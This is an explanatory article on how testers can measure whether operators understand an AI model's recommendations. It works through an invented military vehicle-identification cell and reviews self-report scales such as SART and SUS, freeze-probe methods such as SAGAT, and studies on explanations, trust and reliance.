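# How to measure whether operators understand an AI system's recommendations

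## What an operator has to understand

Many AI systems propose an action or judgment and leave the decision to a person. For example, a hospital system suggests a diagnosis and a doctor confirms it, or a military system labels a vehicle hostile and an officer accepts or rejects the label. This person is the operator, and what the system proposes in a single case is its recommendation. Requiring approval works as a safeguard only if operators know what they are approving, why the system proposed it, and when the system is likely to be wrong. An operator who knows none of this can still approve a recommendation, and the record will look the same as the record of an informed approval.

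Somebody therefore has to find out what operators understand, and some official rules require them to understand the system. Most of the methods come from two research fields. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested what pilots and air traffic controllers know about their surroundings. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make systems give usable reasons for their outputs, have had to ask whether those reasons help anyone.

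The armed forces already depend on operators' understanding of AI recommendations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven had about 50,000 users that January and more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon figures in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These figures don't show how closely anyone examined a given recommendation. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

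### An invented identification cell

The example here is an identification cell, a small team at a headquarters that judges whether reported vehicles are military or civilian. The cell and all its figures are invented. It receives reports from drones, patrols and radio listeners. For each report, a language-model assistant processes the text and images together with a map and a log of earlier sightings. It then produces a recommendation, "military" or "civilian", and a rationale, the few sentences it gives as its reasons. The operator reads both, can open the underlying material, and enters a judgment. Officers elsewhere use that judgment when they decide what to do about the vehicle. The cell can err by calling an ambulance military or a rocket launcher civilian, and the two mistakes harm different people.

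A patrol reports four trucks heading north after dark without headlights. The assistant recommends classifying them as military. Its rationale lists the trucks' even spacing, the lack of headlights and a depot eleven kilometres up the road. The operator agrees and opens the next report.

Testers cannot tell from an operator's click alone whether the operator understood the recommendation. In an exercise, they would also have the ground truth, the correct answer for the case, which they keep from the operator. They could then tell whether the operator was right, but not whether the operator had weighed the evidence or simply agreed with the recommendation.

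### The situation, the system and its reliability

The operator might have understood any one of three things without understanding the other two. The first is the situation, which includes the trucks, the road, who uses it and what is likely to happen next. The second is the system, meaning what the assistant puts out for a given sort of report and which details drive that output. The third is the assistant's reliability in this case, meaning the chance that this particular recommendation is wrong.

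Suppose one operator has watched this sector for six months but joined the cell only this morning. She recognises the trucks as a farm co-operative's grain run, knows that the drivers switch off their lights for fear of drones, and expects them at the mill by midnight. She does not know how the assistant tends to assess trucks at night. She can correct the assistant without understanding it when she already knows the answer, but otherwise she cannot tell whether its recommendation deserves any weight.

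Her colleague has used the assistant for weeks and can predict its output without being able to judge whether it is right. He knows it will label four trucks without lights "military" and the same trucks with lights on "civilian". He learned this from the outputs rather than the rationales, since a rationale may not reflect what produced the recommendation. But he has not looked at the map, does not know who drives that road, and has never seen the assistant's answers compared with the truth.

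Another operator has learned from a training note only that the assistant is wrong four times in ten when a report relies on a single thermal image taken in rain. The report on her screen relies on such an image, so she asks for a second look. She does not know what the vehicle is or why rain affects the assistant's accuracy.

She could not have learned this from an overall accuracy figure. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 per cent of all reports, but on only 60 per cent of those that rest on a thermal image taken in rain. If one report in ten is of that kind, those reports contain 40 per cent of its errors, and an operator who remembers only the overall figure will be most overconfident about them. Language models have this problem because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, their reliability varies enormously from task to task.

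Research on explanations has tended to focus on the system. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), a paper on self-driving cars, adapts a framework by Sanneman and Shah in which people in the loop must know what the AI decided, why it decided that, and what it will decide in the next similar state. The list is reasonable, but it doesn't include knowing whether the decision is good, so an operator could meet all three requirements with an assistant that is always wrong.

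### Perception, comprehension and projection

The account of what an operator has to understand about the situation itself is older and more settled. In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending what they mean and projecting their status into the near future. She used the term for a state of knowledge and called the process of reaching it situation assessment. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) adopts her distinction.

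Her definition gives three levels. In the cell, perception (Level 1) is noticing that four trucks are on that road without lights. Comprehension (Level 2) is combining this with the harvest, the curfew and the depot to understand what it means. Projection (Level 3) is expecting the trucks to turn off at the mill or carry on towards the depot. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, give the parallel case of an air traffic controller, who perceives each aircraft's position, comprehends its intended course and projects whether two courses will cross. They add that awareness requires knowing only what is critical to the task. The colour of the trucks, for example, matters only if somebody in the area paints theirs differently.

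An operator can do well at one level and still fail at the one above it. Experience helps at all three, but experts take in a scene so efficiently that they can miss a detail that contradicts what they expected. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which people monitoring an automated system had worse comprehension under full automation than under partial automation or none. The experiment long predates language models, but the cell's operators are in a similar position because the assistant combines the information for them. A tester therefore has reason to examine comprehension closely, and should not be reassured when an operator can repeat the number of trucks.

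Some researchers have carried the three levels over to the AI itself. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Level 1 concerns the current state of the world, Level 2 the AI agent's current decision-making, and Level 3 the agent's future behaviour. The scheme is handy, but it changes subject on the way up. An operator could do well on its upper levels, about the agent, without any idea where the trucks are going. Two separate sets of questions avoid this:

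| Level | About the vehicles | About the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many trucks did the patrol report, and on which road? | What did the assistant recommend? |
| Comprehension | What would trucks be doing on that road at that hour? | Which details of the report drove the recommendation? |
| Projection | Where will the trucks be in half an hour? | What would the assistant recommend if the trucks had their lights on? |

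An operator could get full marks in both columns and still not know whether a particular recommendation is likely to be wrong. Measuring that takes a separate question or test.

### What understanding is easily taken for

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, such as accepting a recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, explains how trust and reliance can diverge. People may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice. People who distrust a system may still have to rely on it, as would happen in the cell whenever reports came in faster than anyone could open the images.

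Understanding is also different from trust. An operator who understands the assistant well might trust it a good deal on daylight convoys and hardly at all in rain. A single trust score would average the two and hide the difference she has understood between those conditions.

Satisfaction is how much operators like working with the system. A clear, confident rationale is equally pleasant to read whether or not it is correct. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. They did not measure this effect, but their argument is a reason to keep "I found the explanation clear" separate from "I could tell that it was wrong".

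Performance, meaning whether the cell's judgments turn out right, can be a very poor measure of what an operator knows, though it is harder to set aside because the commander wants right judgments. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 reports out of 100. One operator accepts every recommendation without reading the reports and scores 90. Another reads every case, catches 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, and mistakenly overrules 8 of the 90 right ones. She scores 88, two points below the operator who read nothing.

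If the enemy then changes its habits so that the assistant is right on only 60 reports in 100, the first operator scores 60. The second scores about 79 if she keeps catching and overruling at the same rates. The two operators already differed before the change, but the first set of scores didn't show it.

Raees and Papangelis point out that people can do well with a highly accurate system by just following its recommendations. Yet the accuracy of the final decision was the most common measure in the experiments they reviewed, used in 16 of the 22.

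Bad results are no more reliable than good ones as evidence of what an operator understood. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that operators sometimes make poor decisions even when their situation awareness is excellent. Green and colleagues call the link between awareness and performance probabilistic, meaning that awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. They advise against inferring awareness from performance alone. Critics of the concept of situation awareness also object that it invites circular reasoning. If the only evidence that a pilot lost awareness is the pilot's mistake, then the loss of awareness cannot explain the mistake. This is a strong objection to inferring lost awareness from accidents, but a much weaker one to measuring awareness separately and then checking whether it predicts anything.

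Appropriate reliance comes closest to understanding. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of it as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. But an operator can understand without relying appropriately, or the reverse. An operator may see that a recommendation is wrong and still let it through because a superior is waiting. The newcomer who knows the grain trucks will correctly overrule the assistant all evening on that road while understanding nothing about the assistant.

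### Inferring understanding from answers and actions

Testers cannot observe understanding directly, and operators' own view of how much they understand also needs checking. Testers can observe how operators answer questions that have a correct answer, and what they do when a case calls for a decision. Some work in explainable AI defines understanding by such abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a proposal by Speith and colleagues that a person understands something if and only if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it, from recognising the content up to designing it. This is a low bar, since one ability is enough, and testers must still decide which abilities the job needs. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. (Comprehension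 here is broader than Endsley's Level 2.) An operator who can state that the assistant is weak on thermal images taken in rain has comprehension, but needs enabledness to spot such a case at three in the morning and send it back. One successful performance doesn't prove much either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cautions that a person may be able to replicate a process without understanding what lies beneath it. An operator who had memorised "no lights, so military" might do this.

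Testers therefore need more than one kind of evidence, which they can gather with four types of test. In situation-awareness probes, they interrupt an exercise to ask the operator factual questions about what is going on, which mainly measures understanding of the situation. In prediction tests, they ask the operator what the system will output before it does so, which measures understanding of the system. To measure whether the operator understands how reliable the system is in the case at hand, testers can plant wrong recommendations or rationales and count how many the operator catches. They can also compute reliance scores by comparing the operator's judgment, both before and after seeing the recommendation, with the ground truth.

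## Why ratings of trust, usability and understanding mislead

In a self-report, operators rate the system or their own trust, satisfaction, confidence or understanding. This takes a sheet of paper and five minutes, while all four types of test take work to prepare, so testers often start with self-reports and sometimes use nothing else. Most operators answer honestly, but their answers describe how the work felt, and an operator can feel well informed about a convoy she has misread.

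### What the questionnaires ask

The System Usability Scale, which the engineer John Brooke published in 1996, consists of ten statements that the operator marks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of them is "I thought the system was easy to use." The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The tester subtracts 1 from the mark for each favourable statement, subtracts the mark for each unfavourable statement from 5, and multiplies the sum of the ten results by 2.5. An operator in the identification cell who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 earns 3 points on each, so her score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but the score is not a percentage. A 75 means she finds the assistant fairly easy to work with, but none of the ten statements concerns whether its output is correct.

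Jian, Bisantz and Drury's widely used trust-in-automation scale, published in 2000, has twelve statements, such as "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs", which the operator rates from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, so testers usually reverse those scores before averaging all twelve. The average measures how much the operator trusts the system, but testers can't use it to tell whether the operator trusts the system too much.

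On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman proposed in 2018, users rate on five points how much they agree that an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful, and that it shows how accurate the system is. The item about accuracy comes close to a question about reliability, but an operator who agrees with it gives only an opinion of the explanation, without an error rate that a tester could compare with the real one. Hoffman and his colleagues meant testers to use the scale alongside measures of users' knowledge and performance.

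Two further questionnaires deal with situation awareness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, has ten items, each of which the operator rates from 1 (low) to 7 (high) after the exercise. As *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out, the items fall into three groups:

- **Demand (D)** on the operator's attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- **Supply (S)** of attention: how alert and focused the operator was, how she divided her attention and how much capacity she had to spare.
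- **Understanding (U)**: how much information she had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed.

The tester adds up each group and computes

SART = U − (D − S)

Scores can run from −14 to 46. Of the ten items, three concern demand, four supply and only three understanding, and none of them has a correct answer.

The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) follows Endsley's three levels more closely. Leaders use it to rate how well they identified the important cues in a mission, understood what was going on and could predict what would come next, and how much mental effort this took. In *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, Matthews and Beal gave it to the platoon leader and one squad leader in each of eight platoons of US Military Academy cadets after an infantry exercise.

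### What pushes the ratings up and down

Operators cannot report what they do not know they missed. Suppose that one of the four trucks on the dark road is an ambulance, and a drone image attached to the report shows this. One operator never opens the image. He later rates his understanding of the situation a 6, because nothing in his memory of the case seems missing or odd. His colleague opens the image, sees a pale vehicle she can't identify, worries about it and gives herself a 4. Her rating is lower partly because she knew more than he did.

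*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, a study of 40 hospital triage nurses, illustrates how large the mismatch between confidence and understanding can be. The researchers asked the nurses factual questions about four elements: the surroundings, the patient, what the information meant and what was likely to happen next. Only 4 nurses got all four right, yet 20 said they were very or extremely confident, so at least 16 of those 20 had missed something. Nurses can be very confident without claiming to be perfect, and most reached a score that the study counts as acceptable. Still, a tester could not have identified the 4 nurses from the confidence ratings alone.

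Workload also affects the ratings, and with SART it does so through the formula. On a quiet night, an operator might rate each understanding item 5, each demand item 2 and each supply item 4, for a score of 15 − (6 − 16) = 25. The next night she receives twice as many reports. She again rates each understanding item 5, but she raises each demand rating to 5 and, because she is more alert, each supply rating to 5 as well. Her score falls to 15 − (15 − 20) = 20, although she rated her understanding the same on both nights.

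Something like this happened to pilots with few flying hours in a simulator study, *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*. When the researchers added a second task to the flying, the average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0. Rated demand rose by 4.4 points and rated supply by 1.6, which together account for 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost. The change in rated understanding narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a study of people who help automated vehicles from a distance, SART scores likewise fell as an added task grew more demanding, but did not differ significantly between the main scenarios. (That study used a version of the scale running from −5 to 13, on which the pilots' 21.5 would be impossible, so nobody should compare SART scores across studies without checking the arithmetic.)

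An operator's overall SART score falls if she notices less, but it also falls if she only works harder. A busy operator probably does notice less, so a lower score may be justified, but a tester has to ask her about the trucks to find out.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people judged a language model's answers more likely to be correct when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A high satisfaction score may therefore show little more than that the cell's assistant writes long explanations.

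How operators use a system can also change their opinion of it, even when the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of a simulated system that detects objects in images. Some participants only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also adjusted the boxes it had drawn. Those who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. All groups thought it got worse during the session, though its accuracy was constant. In two further experiments, where the system sorted texts by topic, participants thought it was getting better, although it was not. If the cell's trust scores drifted during a week of trials, the cause might be a change in the assistant, the operators' growing knowledge of it, or the work of correcting it.

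Ratings also depend on how the task turned out. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who did well may rate their awareness favourably even if it was low, and that people who did badly may underrate theirs. An operator who approved the label "military" without reading the report and then hears that the trucks were carrying rockets will probably remember understanding the case well. Testers can limit this bias by collecting ratings before anyone learns the results, but operators often have their own idea of how things went.

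Operators usually fill in these forms after the mission, and Green and colleagues warn that memory may distort the ratings because military test missions are often long and tiring. After a twelve-hour shift of 140 reports, an operator has to sum them all up in one number for "understanding", and the grain trucks at the start of the shift may barely affect that number. More frequent forms would rely less on memory but would tire operators more and interrupt their work. Testers can instead have an expert observe and rate the operator during the mission. This avoids relying on the operator's memory, but the expert sees only behaviour and may not be able to tell whether an operator who stares at an image for a minute is weighing it or half asleep.

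### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which matters for any question that asks operators how well they understand an AI system. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller or absent for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films or how to carry out a procedure, so people apparently judge those kinds of knowledge more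 accurately.

Part of their explanation was that people mistake familiarity with a device's visible parts for knowledge of how the parts work together. An operator who uses the assistant every day has seen hundreds of rationales that mention spacing, lights and nearby depots, and these items feel to her like the parts of a mechanism. She might well rate her understanding of how the assistant reaches its recommendations at 6 out of 7. But she might want to change that rating if the tester then asked her to write down how the assistant gets from a patrol report to the word "military", and what it does when the image and the report conflict.

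Testers can use this by asking operators for the written account first and the rating afterwards. The rating will probably be lower, but it will still not measure understanding, because an operator may not notice that her account is wrong. If the system is a language model, she may also have learned her account from the model's rationales, which do not necessarily reflect what produced the recommendations.

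### Ratings compared with factual questions and with performance

*The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley, compared operators' ratings of their own situation awareness with their answers to factual questions asked during an exercise. The questions were asked using either SAGAT, which freezes the simulation first, or SPAM, which leaves it running. Some studies found moderate correlations between the SART self-rating scale and the factual answers, but most found no significant correlation. Results for two related self-rating scales, MARS and the Crew Awareness Rating Scale, were inconsistent. Another scale, intended for tasks in which little happens, did correlate with SAGAT in a train-driving simulator, but only one study tested it. Moens and colleagues surveyed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and all the evidence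 they found on whether awareness self-ratings are valid came from Endsley's meta-analysis.

Endsley argues that self-ratings reflect operators' confidence and workload more than their awareness. Moens and colleagues describe a study that supports her. It used QUASA, which asks operators factual questions and how sure they are of their answers. Scores on SART, a self-rating of awareness, correlated positively with operators' confidence and negatively with their accuracy. This is a single study, and Endsley's argument would hold even if SART scores were unrelated to accuracy. If the same pattern held in the cell, a commander who picked the operators with the highest SART scores would tend to get the more confident and less accurate ones.

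The meta-analysis warrants caution because Endsley devised SAGAT, and a missing correlation between two measures does not by itself show which is at fault. A small study may also fail to detect a weak correlation. Whatever the correlation, testers can check an answer to "How many trucks did the patrol report?" against the ground truth, but they have nothing against which to check a rating of 5 for "information quality".

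These ratings are also weakly linked to performance. Green and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bakdash and others in which SART predicted overall mission performance significantly but weakly, and MARS did not predict it. Matthews and Beal had described MARS as already validated in earlier missions, so when a manual calls a scale validated, a tester should ask what it was compared with.

*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, and individual effects could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.15 and 0.60. The average corresponds to only about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). The ten measures include factual questions as well as ratings, so SART's weak link with performance is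 not much of an argument against SART in particular. A stronger argument is that SART ratings do not match what operators can correctly report.

### Trusting one explanation and catching errors with another

The awareness studies provide little evidence about explanations from an AI system. On that subject, researchers most need to know the experiment with pictures of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). It tested whether two common shortcuts in evaluating explanations can predict how well people decide with an AI's help. One shortcut is to ask people what they think of the system, and the other is to have them predict the AI's output instead of making a real decision.

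Participants saw 24 images of plates of food, and the question each time was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. Participants who received explanations saw 12 images with each of two styles, which Buçinca and colleagues call inductive and deductive. Inductive explanations ("examples") showed four other plates that the AI categorised as similar, leaving the participant to work out what they had in common. Deductive explanations ("ingredient lists") gave the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Both styles could reveal a mistake by the AI, for example when the plate held churros with chocolate but the similar plates all held sweet potato fries.

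In the first experiment, 183 people recruited online saw each image with the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 18 without the AI, 19 with its recommendations only, and 65 with recommendations and explanations. The table gives the main results for the two explanation styles, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

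| Experiment and measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding for oneself: trust | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making real decisions compared a version of the AI that gave ingredient lists with one that gave examples. Of these people, 65 per cent said they trusted the ingredient-list version more, 68 per cent found it more helpful and 63 per cent preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with examples. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the version that left people less able to get the right answer when the AI was wrong.

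The ratings of understanding were no better a guide. After every question, participants rated how far they agreed that they understood how the AI had made its recommendation. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two styles, despite the 15-point gap in how participants dealt with errors. Explanations did raise rated understanding overall, from 3.67 to 3.84.

Overall accuracy would also have hidden the gap. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74 per cent with examples and 73 per cent with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues found the difference only because they separated the cases in which the AI was wrong.

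People who predicted the AI's output trusted the version with examples more, and 62 per cent said they would prefer it for evaluating food. People who used the AI to make decisions favoured ingredient lists. Prediction accuracy was the same for both styles, so it did not indicate that one of them would help people catch more errors. Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains this. People must study an explanation to predict the AI's output from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction task had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding to understand. Those making decisions may have avoided that effort and accepted the AI's recommendations, perhaps also taking the harder explanation for the more competent one.

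In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task had. Talking probably made them attend to the explanations more than they otherwise would. If an interviewer asks operators to think aloud, their opinions may therefore reflect closer attention to the explanations than they give in normal work.

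The evidence from this experiment is limited, because the participants were online workers judging plates of food for a few dollars, with nothing at stake, and the difference in trust was about a quarter of a point. Buçinca and colleagues ran both experiments again with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is between explanation styles, so it doesn't establish that the individuals who trusted the AI most were the worst at catching its errors. The result is still useful to a tester choosing between two versions of a system, because it shows that people can miss more of the AI's errors with the version they rate higher.

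Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work that supports the same conclusion. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. Trust ratings from participants who saw the misleading explanations would have made the model look successful.

### How people judge their own work with a language model

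In experiments with language models, people have also rated themselves inaccurately. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logical problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. On this evidence, operators with the best technical background may need checking more than the others do, although a commander might naturally trust their own reports of how well they are doing.

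Experienced professionals doing familiar work can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein of the evaluation group METR published an experiment in which 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed they had saved 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with the tools. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about present systems. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

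Neither experiment asked people how well they understood the AI, and neither involved anything like a military headquarters. But questionnaires for operators often include some version of "the assistant helped me do my job better", and people in these experiments answered such a question wrongly. Operators in the cell would have even less evidence to base an answer on, because a developer can at least check how long a task took, while an operator may never learn what was in the trucks.

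### What questionnaires can answer

Questionnaires cost almost nothing, don't disturb the exercise, and can be reused for different systems and missions. Green and colleagues don't consider subjective measures inherently inferior to objective ones, because the two measure different things. They think a well-tested questionnaire may be enough for a system that may affect situation awareness but isn't meant to improve it. They advise against relying on one when awareness is a critical part of the system's purpose, as it is for an assistant that tells operators which vehicles are military.

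Ratings are a sensible way to learn things only the operator can report, such as whether the assistant's constant alerts annoy her, whether she is exhausted by midnight, or whether she would switch it off given the choice. These answers are useful because an operator who dislikes the assistant may stop opening its rationales, and then it hardly matters how good they are. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations, and want testers to use such ratings alongside measures of performance.

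Low ratings of understanding also deserve more attention than high ones. An operator who says "I could not follow why it called those trucks military" has usually run into a specific problem, which a tester can ask about. An operator who says he followed everything may be right, or he may have missed something, such as an ambulance among the trucks.

The division of labour looks roughly like this:

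| A questionnaire can answer | Testers need another measure to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the operator find the assistant easy to use? | Does she notice when a report contradicts its recommendation? |
| Does she like its rationales? | Can she tell a sound rationale from a faulty one? |
| Does she feel she knows how it works? | Can she say what it will recommend for the next report? |
| How much does she trust it? | Does she follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong? |
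| Did the shift wear her out? | Did she know where the trucks were going? |

Ratings are more dependable when testers keep the form short, hand it out soon after the work and collect it before anyone announces the results. Testers who use SART should report demand, supply and understanding separately, because the combined score can fall for reasons unrelated to understanding. They should not average a trust or satisfaction score with the results of a factual test, because an operator's satisfaction with the assistant could then offset her wrong answers.

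## Freezing the exercise and asking questions

Testers can find out whether an operator knows where the trucks are going by stopping the exercise and asking her. In the late 1980s Endsley made this into a procedure called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation when the operator doesn't expect it, blank the screens, ask her factual questions and compare her answers with what was true in the simulation at that moment. Endsley gives instructions for SAGAT and replies to some of her critics in a conference volume, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995).

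### Working out what to ask

Testers do most of the work before the exercise. They need a list of what the operator has to know, and they usually get it from a goal-directed task analysis. As Green and colleagues describe it, testers interview people who know the job and build a hierarchy that links the operator's goals to the decisions they require, and each decision to the information it depends on. They then sort that information into perception, comprehension and projection, and write queries for each level.

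In the identification cell, one goal might be to make sure nobody labels an ambulance as military. For every column, the operator then has to decide whether each vehicle is what it seems. To do that, she must notice the vehicles' shapes and markings, work out whether the local clinic's ambulance normally travels with farm trucks, and judge whether the column will stop at the clinic or drive past. A tester who had never done the job would probably leave out that she also has to know how old the drone image is, but an experienced officer might add it, because a vehicle can join a column after the drone has left.

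The method depends heavily on who carries it out. Moens and colleagues note that the published guidance on task analysis is largely conceptual, and that choosing queries takes expert judgement even though scoring them is objective. Two teams could therefore analyse the same job and produce different tests. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a test's items agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72; a common minimum is 0.7. A low value is less worrying here than in a questionnaire, since an operator can easily know which road the trucks are on without knowing where they are heading. It is still a reason to publish the queries, as Moens and colleagues advise, so that others can judge their quality.

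### Running a freeze

Operators practise first. Endsley found that three to five practice freezes are usually enough for people to get used to the procedure and learn how to answer each query. Testers tell operators to do their job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.

The freezes have to come at random times. If the exercise always stopped just after an ambulance appeared, operators would soon work this out, as participants in earlier studies did, and prepare for the questions. Endsley's informal rule was to have no freeze in the first three to five minutes, while operators are still building a picture of the situation, and no two freezes within a minute of each other. Moens and colleagues recommend leaving three to six minutes between freezes, having at least two or three freezes in each scenario, and limiting each freeze to two minutes.

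When testers freeze the exercise, they must hide every source of information. In the cell, these are the assistant's panel, the reports, the wall map and the operator's own notes. Operators who work together all stop at once, answer without talking and restart together. Testers mark unanswered queries as wrong and encourage operators to guess when unsure, because operators also act on informed guesses in real work.

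Each freeze uses a random selection from the full list of queries. Moens and colleagues suggest asking 10 to 15 per freeze. In a two-minute freeze, that leaves 8 to 12 seconds for each query, so the answers must be short, such as a place on a map, a number or a choice from a list. A query like "Describe the situation" would take too long to answer.

Testers then score each answer right or wrong against the simulator's record, usually with some tolerance. In Endsley's example, a pilot's answer may be close enough if it is within 10 miles per hour of the true ground speed. The simulator may not have answers to queries about meaning or the future, so an expert who can see the whole scenario supplies them. Testers should keep results separate for each query, or at least for each level, because in a single total, remembering how many trucks there are could make up for not knowing where they are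 going.

Testers need more answers to each query than they may expect. Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers per query have been adequate for each version of a system when the same people use all the versions. Suppose 12 operators each complete four exercises with three freezes per exercise, for a total of 144 freezes. If each freeze uses 10 of 30 queries, testers get about 48 answers to each query. If 36 of those are right, the score is 75 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because this calculation treats the 48 answers as if they came from 48 different people.

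### Queries about the vehicles and about the assistant

Suppose the exercise stops at 22:40, while an operator is working on the patrol's report of the four trucks, one of them the ambulance in the drone image. The operator might get these queries:

| Subject and level | Query | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, perception | Mark the column's last reported position on this blank map. | Simulator record, within 500 metres |
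| Vehicles, perception | Is the newest image of the column less than 10 minutes old, 10 to 30 minutes old, or older? | Simulator record |
| Vehicles, comprehension | Which vehicle, if any, does not belong with the others? | Expert who can see the whole scenario |
| Vehicles, projection | Which junction will the column reach next? | Route in the exercise script |
| Assistant, perception | What did the assistant recommend for this report? | System log |
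| Assistant, perception | Which of these six items did its rationale cite? | Saved text of the rationale |
| Assistant, comprehension | Which of these six items did the recommendation depend on most? | Reruns of the assistant with one item removed each time |
| Assistant, projection | What would it recommend if the image showed a red cross on one truck? | Rerun with the altered image |

Some of these queries are easy to guess. An operator who doesn't know what the assistant recommended has an even chance of picking the right one of two labels, so a score of 60 per cent on that query is only slightly better than guessing, whereas 60 per cent on the map query is respectable.

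The queries about what the rationale cited and what the recommendation depended on look alike but need different answer keys. Testers can score the first against the saved text, and it shows whether the operator read the rationale. For the second, they have to remove one detail at a time from the report, such as the headlights or the spacing, and rerun the assistant to see whether the label changes. They should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Sometimes no single removal changes the label because either of two details is enough to produce it. The query then has no correct answer, and testers should drop it.

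The idea of asking about the system at all three levels comes from *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022), whose framework the self-driving study adapted. The paper matches what the system does, why it does it and what it will do next to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Comprehension also covers what a decision means in terms of the system's goals, and projection also covers what would have to change for the system to do something else. Users can make predictions by forward simulation, in which they work out the result of a changed input, or by backward reasoning, in which they work out which input would produce a desired result. The red cross query tests forward simulation. A query that tests backward reasoning, such as "What is the smallest change to this report that would make the assistant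 say 'civilian'?", is probably harder.

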